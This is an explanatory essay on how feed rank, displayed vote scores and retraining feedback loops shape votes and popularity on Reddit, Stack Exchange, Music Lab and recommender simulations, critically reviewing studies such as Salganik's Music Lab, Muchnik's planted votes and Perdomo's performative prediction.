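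The researchers then estimated how many new comments a typical post would get at each rank in the feed, excluding toxic comments and those that moderators had removed. A typical post gained about one comment a minute at the top. The rate fell fairly steadily from rank 2 to rank 80 and then dropped sharply.

Posts just above and below rank 80 should be about equally good, so the sudden drop in comments suggests that fewer people see the lower ones. Perhaps many readers stop scrolling there, or have to wait for more posts to load, but the study did not test either explanation. It counted comments rather than votes. If comments fall because fewer people read a post, votes should fall too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

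These patterns are correlations, so a higher rank may not cause the additional comments. Reddit moves posts up because they are attracting activity, and those posts would probably have received more comments even if they had stayed where they were.

To get closer to cause and effect, Chan and colleagues compared posts that moved up with similar posts that did not, matching them on age, current rank, time spent at that rank, words in the title, and the number and rate of comments. Posts that rose by at least one place got 8% more comments over the next two minutes than their matches, and those that rose by at least five got 10% more. A similar comparison in the other direction found that posts with more than 11 comments in ten minutes had about 11% higher odds of moving up. Taken at face value, these results form a counting loop in which comments, rather than votes, raise a post's rank and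 a higher rank brings more comments.

However, the researchers do not list votes among the factors they matched on. Recent votes were the strongest predictor of a rise in rank, and posts with more of them also tended to get more comments later. A post with a burst of upvotes could therefore both climb and draw comments, and the comparison would count the extra comments as an effect of the climb. The true effect of rank may be smaller than 8 to 10%. The researchers say they cannot claim "true causality" because they had no control over the ranking and may have missed other influences. An experiment that moved posts at random would settle this, but only Reddit could run one on its own feed.

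Reddit has reduced the role of r/popular since the study. In December 2025, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced in *Beyond the Front Page of the Internet* that the company would stop showing the feed to new users, who had seen it by default, and would remove it from the app's main group of feeds for anyone who did not read it regularly. Huffman complained that r/popular showed what the most active users liked, which gave a false impression of Reddit as a whole. His complaint fits the examination model, since people who open the site often and scroll far have more chances to vote.

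Reddit has since moved further towards personal feeds. On October 28, Oberoi (2026) reported in *Reddit is taking a page out of TikTok's book* that the company was splitting its home page into two feeds. "Following" shows only posts from communities the user has joined, while "For You" adds personalized recommendations. When each viewer gets a different order, a post no longer has one rank that an outsider can record.

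Repeating the audit will soon be impossible. Chan and colleagues collected their data through Reddit's public API, which lets outside programs read the site. Reddit will end the last public access to the API in March 2027, according to a company notice quoted in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026).

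## Seeing a score changes how people vote

Many forums show a vote score beside each comment. Someone reading the beetle thread at two o'clock sees a 20 beside the joke and a 1 beside the entomologist's correction. The reader may take these scores as a hint about which comment is better, and vote accordingly. Social influence is the change in a person's vote caused by seeing how others have voted.

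In the examination model, position bias changes the first factor, who reads a comment, while social influence changes the second, how those readers vote.

Both effects help whichever comment is ahead. In the example of comments A and B, B needed upvotes from more than 40% of its readers to catch up with A, the weaker comment above it. If a high displayed score raised A's upvote rate from 10% to 12.5%, B would need more than 50%.

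A displayed score can also attract readers. Someone skimming a long thread may stop at a comment with 300 points and skip its neighbours. The score can therefore change who reads the comment without changing its position or anyone's opinion of it. Many experiments measure this effect and social influence together.

### An experiment that would separate them

On a site that sorts by votes, the comment with the highest number usually has the best position too. An experimenter could break this link by choosing at random both where a comment appears and which number viewers see beside it. Suppose the two slots have the same readership as in the example of A and B, 80% and 20% of viewers, and that 10% of readers upvote a certain comment when it shows a low score and 12% when it shows a high one. A thousand viewers would then give it these votes:

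| Position | Low score shown | High score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Top slot | 80 | 96 |
| Slot below | 20 | 24 |

The top slot multiplies the votes by 4 whichever score people see, and the high score multiplies them by 1.2 in either slot. A site that sorts by votes mostly produces two of the four combinations, a high score in the top slot and a low score below. An outsider would see 96 votes for the first and 20 for the second, and could not tell how much of the difference came from the displayed score. To find out whether the score changed readers' opinions or drew more readers, the experimenter would also have to record who read the comment.

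Researchers who don't control a platform sometimes try to separate the effects statistically. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) did this for Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, using instrumental variables. This method relies on finding something that affects later votes only through the factor under study. Ordinary regression overstated the influence of an answer's initial votes by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3, and understated the influence of its initial position by a factor of up to 1.9.

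The overstatement makes sense because a good answer attracts both early and late votes, so ordinary regression mistakes some of the effect of its quality for an effect of the early votes. But the corrected figures are reliable only if the instruments are valid. Data can show that an instrument is related to the score or position, but researchers have to argue that it affects later votes only through that score or position.

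### Eight histories of 48 songs

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on displayed popularity. It used a purpose-built website, Music Lab, which offered 48 songs by unknown bands. The 14,341 participants, recruited mostly through a website popular with American teenagers, chose a song from a menu, rated it while it played, and could then download it.

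The site assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each. They also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the eight worlds were separate runs of the same process.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. In the autumn of 2004, the menu was a grid in which each participant saw the songs in a different random order, so no song had a better position on average. In the following months, the menu was a single column, in which participants in the eight worlds saw the most downloaded songs first and the independent group saw the songs in random order.

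Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They defined its quality as its share in the independent group, where people couldn't see what others chose, so quality here means popularity without social influence. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all songs have equal shares and approaches 1 if a single song gets every download. They measured unpredictability by comparing each song's share between every pair of worlds. A song with 5% of the downloads in one world and 1% in another would differ by 4 percentage points.

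In both experiments, success was more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, and it was less predictable. Better songs did better on average. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Success was more unequal and less predictable with the sorted column than with the grid.

The order in the grid was random, so position bias can't explain why its worlds were more unequal. But the download counts could have affected either which songs people played or what they thought of them. The totals in the paper's supplement suggest that the counts mainly affected which songs people played. In the grid experiment, 30% of plays led to a download when people saw the counts and 29% when they didn't. In the column experiment, the figures were 40% and 39%. These averages could hide a rise for popular songs and a fall for unpopular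 ones. Still, half the participants played at most one of the 48 songs, so a count that affected that choice could have a large effect on downloads.

Salganik and colleagues treat the sorted column as a stronger form of social influence, but sorting also put popular songs in the positions that people see first. No group saw a sorted list without the counts, so the experiment can't show how much of the extra inequality came from position. The two experiments also differed in layout and participants. Women and girls made up 36% of the participants in the grid experiment and 74% in the column experiment, because the recruits came from different parts of the teen website. Salganik and colleagues doubt that this had a substantial effect.

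A later Music Lab experiment with 12,207 participants tested whether false popularity could become real. Salganik and Watts (*Leading the Herd Astray*, 2008) inverted the songs' popularity, so that the least downloaded appeared to be the most downloaded. Most songs moved towards their false popularity over time. Quality can't explain this, because the songs shown as most popular were the ones earlier participants had liked least.

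### Counts and positions pulled apart

*Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals* (Hogg and Lerman, 2014) came closer to the design in the table. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and showed them the titles and summaries of 100 science stories. Participants voted for the ones they found interesting and could click through to the full text.

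One group saw the stories in random order without vote counts. Since every story appeared in many positions, the researchers could estimate both factors of the examination model. When someone looked at a story, the most appealing ones were about five times as likely to get a vote as the least appealing. A story at the top of the list got about five times as much attention as one in the middle.

Other groups saw the vote counts too, either with the stories in a fixed order or with the most recently upvoted story first. The model predicted each story's votes using only its appeal and position, so the researchers could attribute systematic differences between the predicted and actual votes to the counts. They concluded that the counts affected a story's popularity about half as much as its position or its content did. Popular stories tended to gain from both position and counts, which widened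 the gap between them and the rest.

Participants who saw counts opened fewer of the full stories, and they favoured stories with higher counts. They voted for 66% of the stories they opened, compared with 50% among participants who saw no counts. Hogg and Lerman conclude that the counts changed people's preferences. But people who open fewer stories may open only the ones they already expect to like, which could explain part of the difference. Most participants never opened a story, so the two percentages describe a minority.

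Hogg and Lerman also report finding in an earlier experiment that list order alone can produce much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had attributed to social influence. Position therefore probably accounted for a good part of what sorting added in Music Lab.

### Random votes on a news site

By planting votes on a real site, researchers can test social influence on people who don't know they are in an experiment. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor published the best-known test of this kind in *Science* in August 2013. Over five months, they randomly assigned comments on a news site similar to Reddit to receive a planted upvote, a planted downvote or, as a control, neither. They could not name the site for legal reasons. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News.

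Glenski and Weninger point out that the site listed comments by how recent they were. A planted vote therefore changed the number beside a comment but not the comment's position, as a test of social influence requires.

A planted upvote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to upvote it, compared with the control group. This is a relative increase, so a 5% chance of an upvote would rise to 6.6%. Comments with a planted upvote also ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating.

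Planted downvotes attracted more downvotes, but also more upvotes that cancelled them out, so they had no lasting effect on average. Aral attributes this to people being more sceptical of negative votes and stepping in to correct them. Duncan Watts, one of the researchers behind Music Lab, told MIT News that the asymmetry would be easier to understand if people on the site generally leaned towards positive votes, and asked whether other sites would show it.

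A general leaning towards upvotes could produce part of the result even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 80% of votes on a site are upvotes, and a planted vote of either kind draws enough attention to a comment to bring in ten extra votes. The comment then gains eight upvotes and two downvotes, or six points. A planted upvote would raise the final score through turnout alone, and the extra votes would more than offset a planted downvote.

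In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) says separating turnout from changed opinions was a sticking point for the journal's reviewers. The researchers had records of how the same people voted on many comments. Planted votes brought in more voters, but there was little sign that planted upvotes drew particularly positive people. Within groups of similar users, though, the share of upvotes changed. Taylor concludes that changed opinions were at least a significant part of the effect.

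The effect also depended on the topic. Planted upvotes raised the ratings of comments on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but had no clear effect for economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The economist Matthew Jackson suggested to MIT News that the difference might have to do with how subjective or emotional a topic is. That would fit politics, but it less clearly explains why business would differ from economics. The topics with no clear effect may also have had too few comments for the study to detect a small one.

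### Random votes on Reddit

Planted votes are harder to interpret on a site that sorts by votes, because they change both a post's score and its rank. This complicates the results of *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026), which used random upvotes on Stack Overflow questions, and of the largest experiments with planted votes on Reddit, which Glenski and Weninger ran from September 2013 to January 2014.

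Every two minutes, a program picked the newest post on Reddit and randomly upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. The vote came at once or after a delay of up to an hour. A second program did the same with the newest comment under a post quickly gaining popularity. Four days later, the programs recorded the final scores, and the researchers subtracted their own votes. They collected 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments.

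| Items | How the site ordered them | Average final score after a random upvote | After a random downvote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments on the news site | By recency | 25% higher | No lasting change |
| Reddit posts | By votes and age | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| Reddit comments | By votes, within each branch of the thread | No significant change | 37% lower |

These averages depend heavily on a few very successful items. At least half of the posts finished with a score of 2 or less, and most comments never received a vote. A single upvote made a post 7.9% more likely to reach 1,000 points and 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000. A downvote made a comment 46.6% less likely to reach 2,000. Upvoted comments didn't differ significantly from the control group in average score, but they did in the whole distribution of scores, which is less sensitive to a few extreme values.

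Glenski and Weninger are confident that the planted upvotes affected posts mostly by making them more visible, which would be a case of position bias. Most votes on Reddit are upvotes, and the site discourages downvotes on posts that follow the rules, so the extra viewers that come with a higher rank generally raise the score further.

The argument is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The researchers could not give a post a higher score without also improving its rank, and they did not measure how many people saw it. The news site's result shows that a number alone can raise later votes, so some of the 11% may well come from social influence. Glenski and Weninger expected an immediate vote to matter more than a late one, but for posts the delay made little difference, so the timing of the vote doesn't separate the effect of score from the effect of rank either.

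Visibility could also explain why downvotes had such different effects on the two sites. On the news site, a downvoted comment stayed where it was, and readers who thought its score unfair could vote it back up. On Reddit, a downvote lowers the comment's rank, so fewer of those readers see it. Glenski and Weninger think downvoted comments probably did so badly because, in a large thread, one downvote could push a comment out of the 200 that Reddit showed by default. They could not check this because they did not record each comment's position in its thread.

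The results for comments also call for caution because the groups differ so much in size. The program was supposed to put each comment into one of the three groups with equal probability, but the upvoted group has 35,704 comments and the control group only 28,952. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Either the assignment was uneven, or comments disappeared from the data at different rates, and the paper doesn't explain which. If the missing comments differed from the rest, their absence would distort the comparison between groups. The three groups of posts are nearly equal in size, so the results for posts are more reliable.

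### Ranks and counts on Reddit screenshots

*The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that varied rank separately from the displayed numbers. It recruited American Reddit users, 585 of whom completed the study, and showed them screenshots of r/popular. The same team also audited r/popular, but there it could only observe the order Reddit chose.

Each screenshot showed ten posts. The researchers made ten versions of each set by repeatedly moving the top post to the bottom, so every post appeared at every rank, nearly always with the same neighbours. Half of the versions showed the numbers of upvotes and comments, and the other half hid them. Each participant looked at three sets, either all with the numbers or all without, and chose one to three posts from each to read more about.

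Rank affected which posts participants chose. They chose the post in the top slot 628 times and the posts in the sixth to tenth slots about 411 times each, roughly a third fewer. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of choosing a post were about 40% lower in the bottom half of the screenshot than in the top slot. Few people were aware of this. When asked how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the posts' content and less than 5% mentioned position.

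The displayed numbers had no detectable effect. Each step down the list lowered the odds of a choice by 6.6%, whether or not the numbers were visible. Showing the numbers changed the odds by an estimated +14% (95% interval −23% to +63%). But this comparison is a weak test of whether people follow the crowd. All ten posts in a screenshot showed their numbers, and participants could choose at most three, so the numbers could shift choices from one post to another without changing the total much.

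Each additional 1,000 upvotes raised the odds that people preferred a post by an estimated 0.3%, with an interval from −0.6% to +1.2%. But most of these posts had tens of thousands of upvotes, so two posts could differ by far more than 1,000. For a difference of 20,000, the interval runs from about 11% lower odds to 27% higher odds for the post with more upvotes. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate effect. As Chan and colleagues point out, the numbers may also be less informative when every post is already popular. A reader probably learns less from the difference between 30,000 and 50,000 upvotes than from the difference between 1 and 20.

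Participants also rated some of the posts for relevance, trustworthiness and quality. Neither rank nor the numbers significantly affected these ratings. However, each post appeared alone in a pop-up window while participants rated it, so they may have forgotten where it had been on the page.

The main limitation is that participants chose what they wanted to read and didn't vote, so the experiment mostly concerns the first factor in the examination model. It shows that rank affects which posts people pick out, even on a screen with only ten of them, but it can't show whether a visible score changes the vote of someone who has read a post. Chan and colleagues defend the use of screenshots by citing research that found people vote on 73% of posts without opening them. That supports the idea that a title and picture are often enough for a decision, but wanting to read more is different from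 approving, since people may want to read a post that they will then downvote.

The screenshots also showed the same numbers and order to everyone who saw a given version, whatever earlier participants did, so the experiment could measure only one pass through the counting loop. In Music Lab, by contrast, each download changed what the next person saw, so small differences could grow.

### When the score is hidden

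If a site hides its scores but still ranks by votes or predicted votes, effects that depend on seeing a number should disappear. These include the 25% rise in ratings on the news site, the extra inequality in Music Lab's grid experiment, and the rise from 50% to 66% in votes for stories that people opened.

The effects of position would remain if scores were hidden. Hogg and Lerman found the fivefold difference in attention between the top and the middle of a list among people who saw no counts, and people shown the screenshots without numbers had a similar preference for the top. If Glenski and Weninger are right about visibility, most of the 11% rise for Reddit posts would remain too. It is unclear how much of the extra inequality in Music Lab's sorted column would remain, because no group saw the sorted list without its counts.

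Even when a site hides scores, readers who know that it puts popular comments first can guess that the top comment has many votes. None of these experiments measured how much that guess changes readers' votes.

Scores can also keep influencing a learned ranker after the site hides them. If the site trains the ranker on votes cast while scores were visible, some of those votes will reflect the displayed scores, and the ranker will learn from them as if they were independent judgments.

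## Training on votes that the ranking itself produced

A model trained on many threads like the beetle thread can give jokes a lead in new threads too. Suppose that comment A in the earlier example is a joke and comment B is an identification, and that the forum has logs of thousands of threads in which the joke was on top. The jokes got 8 votes per hundred impressions and the identifications got 6, even though people who read an identification upvoted it three times as often as people who read a joke. A model that ignores position therefore puts a new joke first. The new threads produce the same 8 and 6 votes, which match the model's predictions, so retraining doesn't change the model.

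### How a few threads can tip the model

The model makes this mistake only if identifications had the top slot in fewer than one in twelve of the logged threads. An identification in the top slot gets 24 votes per hundred impressions, and the joke below it gets 2. If identifications were on top in a share *q* of the threads, they averaged 6 + 18*q* votes per hundred impressions and the jokes averaged 8 − 6*q*. The averages are equal when *q* is 1/12.

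If the site orders new threads purely by predicted vote, and engineers train each version of the model only on threads that the previous version ordered, a small difference in the first logs can determine how every later version ranks threads.

| Identification on top in the first logs | Votes per 100 impressions, jokes | Votes per 100 impressions, identifications | What the model puts first | Jokes and identifications in the next logs |
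|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of threads | 7.7 | 6.9 | Jokes, in every thread | 8 and 6 |
| 10% of threads | 7.4 | 7.8 | Identifications, in every thread | 2 and 24 |

The training loop causes harm when the same kind of comment has a head start in nearly every thread. That is plausible for the beetle forum, where someone can write a joke in five minutes and the entomologist arrives hours later. Luck alone would not produce this harm. When A and B started level and early votes decided the order, the weaker comment stayed on top permanently in only one thread out of twelve. A model trained on such threads would rank identifications first everywhere, because they did well in most of them, and this would correct the unlucky threads. Ranking by vote counts can lead to errors in some threads and not others, whereas a trained model tends to make the same choice in all of them, whether it is right or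 wrong.

The mistake also disappears if the model accounts for position. If the site knows that 80% of viewers read the top comment and 20% read the one below, it can divide the jokes' 8% by 0.8 and the identifications' 6% by 0.2 to get the true upvote rates of 10% and 30%. But it can't estimate those reading rates from logs in which jokes were always on top, because it can't separate the effect of the slot from the effect of the comment type. Even without a correction, identifications in the lower slot would overtake jokes if more than 40% of their readers upvoted them. If the model has no feature that distinguishes jokes from identifications, it can't carry the mistake over to other comments.

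### Missing votes, altered votes and altered tastes

Vote logs can be poor training data for three reasons. A label is missing if the viewer never read the comment, so nobody knows whether they would have upvoted it. A label is confounded if the viewer read the comment but the way the site showed it affected their vote, for example because they trusted the top slot or saw a high score. A label can also accurately record what the viewer likes after earlier rankings have changed their tastes.

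The classification by Pagan and colleagues separates these cases. It has five feedback loops, which differ in what the system's decisions change.

| Loop | What the ranking changes | On a forum |
|---|---|---|
| ML model loop | Which labels reach the training data | Few people read the bottom comment, so few opinions of it enter the logs |
| Outcome loop | The label | A reader upvotes a comment because it is on top |
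| Individual loop | The person's tastes | Someone who sees many jokes comes to like jokes more |
| Feature loop | The inputs to the model | A comment near the top gains likes, which the model takes as an input |
| Sampling loop | Who is there to vote | People who dislike jokes leave |

Missing and confounded labels are hard to tell apart in real logs. If a site records every unread comment as "not upvoted", it turns a missing label into a false one. Dropping the rows for unread comments would fix the problem in the example of A and B, but a displayed score would still have influenced the people who did read the comments.

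Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop with a recommender that predicted how interested each of 1,000 users was in a single item and showed it to anyone whose predicted chance of clicking was above 50%. One group of users liked the item much more than the other. To study missing labels, the researchers started with an untrained model and trained it only on data from users who were shown the item. Its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group but took much longer to become accurate for the other. Random noise occasionally led the system to show the item to someone in the less interested group, and the few labels from these users eventually removed the error.

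Confounded labels caused errors that further training didn't correct. When showing the item raised a person's chance of clicking by 20 percentage points and withholding it lowered the chance by as much, the retrained model's predictions drifted away from people's real interests. The model ended up overestimating the keener group's interest by about 20 points and underestimating the other group's by about 20. The size of these errors follows from the numbers the researchers chose, but it makes sense that confounded labels did more lasting harm than missing ones. A model can learn from a few missing labels once they arrive, while adding more distorted labels only reinforces the error.

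Feedback can also reduce a bias. In another of the simulations, the system initially underestimated one group's interest because its record of their past clicks was wrong. Each recommendation produced a new, accurate record, and the error disappeared.

### When retraining settles down

A prediction that changes what it predicts is called performative. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when engineers keep retraining a model in this situation. Let *θ* stand for the model's adjustable numbers, *D*(*θ*) for the data that people produce while the site uses that model, and *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) for the penalty on one example *z*. Each round of retraining picks the model that would have done best on the data from the round before:

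$$
\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)} \, \ell(z;\theta)
$$

A model is performatively stable if this step returns the same model, so that it makes the best possible predictions for the data it helped to produce:

$$
\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_{PS})} \, \ell(z;\theta)
$$

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast, and the same arithmetic works for votes. Suppose a kind of comment would get upvotes on 6% of impressions if the prediction had no effect, and each percentage point of predicted upvote rate adds 0.4 points to the real rate. A first prediction of 6% produces a rate of 8.4%. Retraining raises the prediction to 8.4%, which produces a rate of 9.4%. The next round produces 9.7%, and the rate approaches 10%. At 10%, the prediction is correct and stops changing,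 but four of the ten points come from the prediction itself. If each point of prediction added a full point or more, the prediction would climb until it reached 100%.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the penalty is smooth, the penalty is strongly convex (it curves upwards enough to have one clear minimum), and a small change in the model changes the data by a small enough amount. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge.

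Sorting breaks the last condition. If a rival comment has a predicted vote of 7%, raising another comment's prediction from 6.9% to 7.1% moves it to the top slot and gives it four times as many readers. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the forum with jokes and identifications, which has two stable models instead of one.

| Stable model | Predicted and actual rate, jokes | Predicted and actual rate, identifications | Votes from 100 viewers | Average penalty per prediction |
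|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes first | 8% | 6% | 14 | 0.25 |
| Identifications first | 2% | 24% | 26 | 0.32 |

Both models predict the right rates, so engineers who check predictions against recent logs will find nothing wrong with either. The average log loss, a penalty commonly used for vote-predicting models, is even lower when jokes are ranked first. Rare votes are easier to predict, because a model that predicts that almost nobody will vote on a comment is nearly always right.

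Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively optimal if it has the lowest average penalty on the data it produces. They show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the penalty is strongly convex and predictions have only a small influence on the data. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out that stable models can be far from optimal without such conditions, and proposes ways to look for the optimum directly. On the forum, however, the performatively optimal model is the one that puts jokes first, although it brings in barely half as many votes. A site that wants useful comments would have to choose its model by some measure other than the accuracy of its predictions.

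Retraining can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth without settling. In an extreme case described by Perdomo and colleagues, an event is certain not to happen if the model gives it a probability of 50% or more, and certain to happen otherwise. A model retrained only on the latest data would then alternate forever between predicting 0% and 100%. Something similar could happen if readers tire of whatever a site ranks first.

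The cycle fades if the engineers train on all the data collected so far. Starting from 0%, the predictions are then 100%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50% and 43%, and they continue to approach 50%. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove a similar general result without assuming anything about how people react to predictions. It requires a training method with "no regret", meaning that its average penalty over many rounds ends up no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If the site picks at random among the versions this method produces, the mixture is approximately stable, and the approximation improves with every round.

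The mixture is necessary because a single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, there may be no known fast way to find it. Simple methods such as gradient descent have no regret when the penalty is convex, which is true of logistic regression but not of the large neural networks that platforms use. Farina and Perdomo suggest that their result helps explain why common training methods prevent runaway feedback. The forum that always puts jokes first has no runaway feedback either, so stability is weak evidence that readers see the better comments.

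### Tastes that move with exposure

So far, readers' tastes have stayed the same, and the model's errors have come only from its logs. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied what happens if recommendations also change tastes. In their model, a person has a level of interest in each item, which can be a single article or a whole category, and that level determines the chance of a click. A click on a shown item usually moves the person's interest a little in one direction, and not clicking moves it by the same amount in the other.

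If clicking an item raises interest in it, someone who starts with a 73% chance of clicking will click more often than not, so their interest tends to grow, which makes the next click more likely. With the largest step the researchers used, a hundred showings would raise the chance to a little over 80% on average. Someone who starts below 50% tends to lose interest. Jiang and colleagues call interests degenerate if they move without limit from where they began, and prove that, under mild conditions, this happens with any item the system keeps showing forever.

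The recommender determines how fast interests become extreme. The researchers ran a simulation 30 times, each for 5,000 steps with five items shown at each step. Interests became extreme fastest with a recommender that knew which items would gain appeal most quickly, followed by one that knew the person's current interests perfectly. Two algorithms that had to learn from clicks were slower, and random recommendations were slowest, though even these led to extremes eventually. Better prediction speeds up the drift in this model because an accurate system shows people what they already like, they click, and the clicks strengthen the liking.

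Adding some randomness to the recommendations doesn't reliably help, because it can lead the system to the items whose appeal grows fastest. Jiang and colleagues found that steadily adding new items works better. If the pool grows quickly enough, the system can limit how often it shows each item, which keeps interest in any one item from growing unchecked.

Comments seem to meet that condition, since new ones appear constantly and most people see a given comment only once or twice. But there are few new kinds of comment. A reader might see jokes under every photograph for years, so a taste for jokes in general could still drift. We can't tell from the simulation whether it would, because the simulation assumes that clicking strengthens or weakens interest without limit and uses no data from real people. If readers grew bored of jokes after seeing many of them, their interest would level off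 or fall.

### What researchers mean by popularity bias

Accurate predictions can concentrate attention even if tastes never change. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, note that small differences in score can produce large differences in visibility. Suppose 30% of readers upvote one comment and 29% upvote another, and the model predicts both rates exactly. In the same two slots as before, the first comment gets 24 votes per hundred viewers and the second gets about 6. Anyone who looks only at the votes would think the first comment far better.

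Whether this counts as popularity bias depends on the definition. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) identifies three definitions in research on recommender systems. The first is the average popularity of the recommended items. The second is how unevenly the system distributes its recommendations, measured for example with the Gini coefficient. The third, called popularity lift, compares the popularity of what a person is shown with the popularity of what that person chose before. If someone's past upvotes went to comments with 20 votes on average and the site now shows them comments averaging 50, the popularity lift is (50 − 20)/20, or 150%.

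A system can do well on one measure and badly on another. A site that shows popular comments only to people who like popular comments has no popularity lift, but its recommendations may still be concentrated on a few items. Averages can also mislead. Schirmer and colleagues point out that a person may like both very popular and very obscure items, and a system that shows them only moderately popular ones could match the average popularity of what they like while missing both tastes.

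None of these measures includes quality, so they can show that a ranker favours popular items, but not that it favours them more than their quality warrants. The same caution applies to the simulations of repeated retraining, most of which measure concentration.

### Simulations of repeated retraining

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt say "algorithmic confounding" occurs when a platform models people's behaviour without accounting for its own recommendations. They simulated 100 people with fixed tastes, so any change in behaviour had to come from the recommendations. At every step, ten new items appeared and each person chose one item they had not chosen before. Their choices depended on how much they expected to like an item and on its rank, with tenth place having about 16% as much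 influence as first.

The researchers tested four kinds of recommender, based on overall popularity, the items' content, friends' choices, or embeddings learned from past choices. They compared these with random recommendations and an ideal system that knew everyone's tastes. In one version, they trained the recommenders once, after 50 steps, and observed the results for another 50. In the other, they retrained them at every step from the tenth to the hundredth.

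To measure how alike people became, they paired each person with the most similar other user and compared the overlap in the pair's choices with the same pair's overlap under the ideal system. When the recommenders were trained only once, the overlap rose slightly and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal level for all four recommenders and kept rising, without a matching gain in how much people liked what they chose. People whose choices had become most like those of the user they were paired with also tended to get less out of the system.

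Comparing single with repeated training does not isolate the effect of feedback, because recommenders could suggest only items that existed when they were last trained. A recommender trained once therefore drew on an ageing list, and since nobody chose an item twice, people gradually used up its best entries. That alone could have made their choices less alike. A fairer test would retrain both versions equally often, one on data shaped by its recommendations and the other on choices made without them.

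Chaney and colleagues also warn about how new models are tested. Engineers often judge a new model by how well it predicts past choices left out of its training data. If an older recommender shaped those choices, the test favours models that resemble that recommender. On the forum that ranks jokes first, a model that put identifications first would do badly in such a test, even though readers would upvote more comments if the site used it.

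More recent simulations start from records of real purchases and listening. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the purchase histories of 2,191 Amazon customers. The researchers trained seven recommenders on the first six months of data, then simulated two years of shopping, retraining the recommenders at the end of every month. For each purchase, a simulated customer either picked from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently, by a rule that favoured popular products and the customer's own past purchases. The researchers varied the share of purchases that came from the list, called the adoption rate, from zero to 100%.

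As adoption rose, each customer's purchases became more evenly spread over the products they bought, while purchases across all customers became more concentrated on a few products. For example, suppose ten forum users each have a different favourite topic, and each gives nine upvotes to that topic and one to jokes. If a new ranker leads them all to split their upvotes five and five, each user's votes become more balanced, but jokes rise from 10% to 50% of all votes. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.4 to 0 for each user and rises from 0.01 to 0.41 for the group.

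Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, repeated the exercise with eight recommenders and added data from the music service Last.fm. The table shows how results differed between no adoption and full adoption at the end of the two simulated years.

| | Amazon, 2025 simulation | Amazon, 2026 simulation | Last.fm, 2026 simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and items | 2,191 people, 1,561 product categories | 1,021 people, 1,448 items | 366 people, 9,254 artists |
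| Concentration of each person's choices | 11% to 35% lower | Slightly lower for most recommenders | Much lower |
| Concentration of all choices together | Higher for most recommenders, by up to 28% | Higher, rising from 0.71 to 0.95 for one recommender | Little change |
| Overlap between people | From 33% lower to 110% higher | More than doubled for three recommenders | At most 15% higher |

The effects depended heavily on the type of recommender. In the 2025 simulation, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories at full adoption and more than doubled the overlap between customers. NeuMF, the most accurate of the seven recommenders, reduced that overlap by a third and left purchases overall about as concentrated as they were without recommendations. A training loop therefore doesn't always make people more alike, and better predictions don't always increase concentration.

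The fall in individual concentration also doesn't necessarily mean that people tried new products. The Gini coefficient here covers only the products a person has bought at least once, so it can fall when someone spreads their purchases more evenly over the same products. Barlacchi and colleagues found something like this in the Last.fm data, where one recommender mostly led people to redistribute their listening among artists they already knew.

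In the 2026 paper, the researchers argue that the gain in individual diversity is an illusion. Higher adoption gave people more balanced choices from the start, but individual concentration rose over the 24 months at every adoption rate. The researchers attribute this rise to the feedback loop, but it also occurred at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed any recommendations. The rule for independent choices favoured popular and familiar items and was updated monthly, so it could have narrowed people's choices by itself. The measure may also have contributed to the rise, because purchase histories grew throughout the simulation, and a person with few purchases has had little chance to buy anything repeatedly.

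Both simulations retrained every recommender monthly, so they show the effect of following recommendations in a system that retrains, but not how much retraining contributes to that effect. The 2025 paper leaves the effect of retraining frequency to future work. In the 2026 simulation, the concentration of all choices rose more and more slowly, which suggests that it was approaching a limit.

### From films and shops to comments

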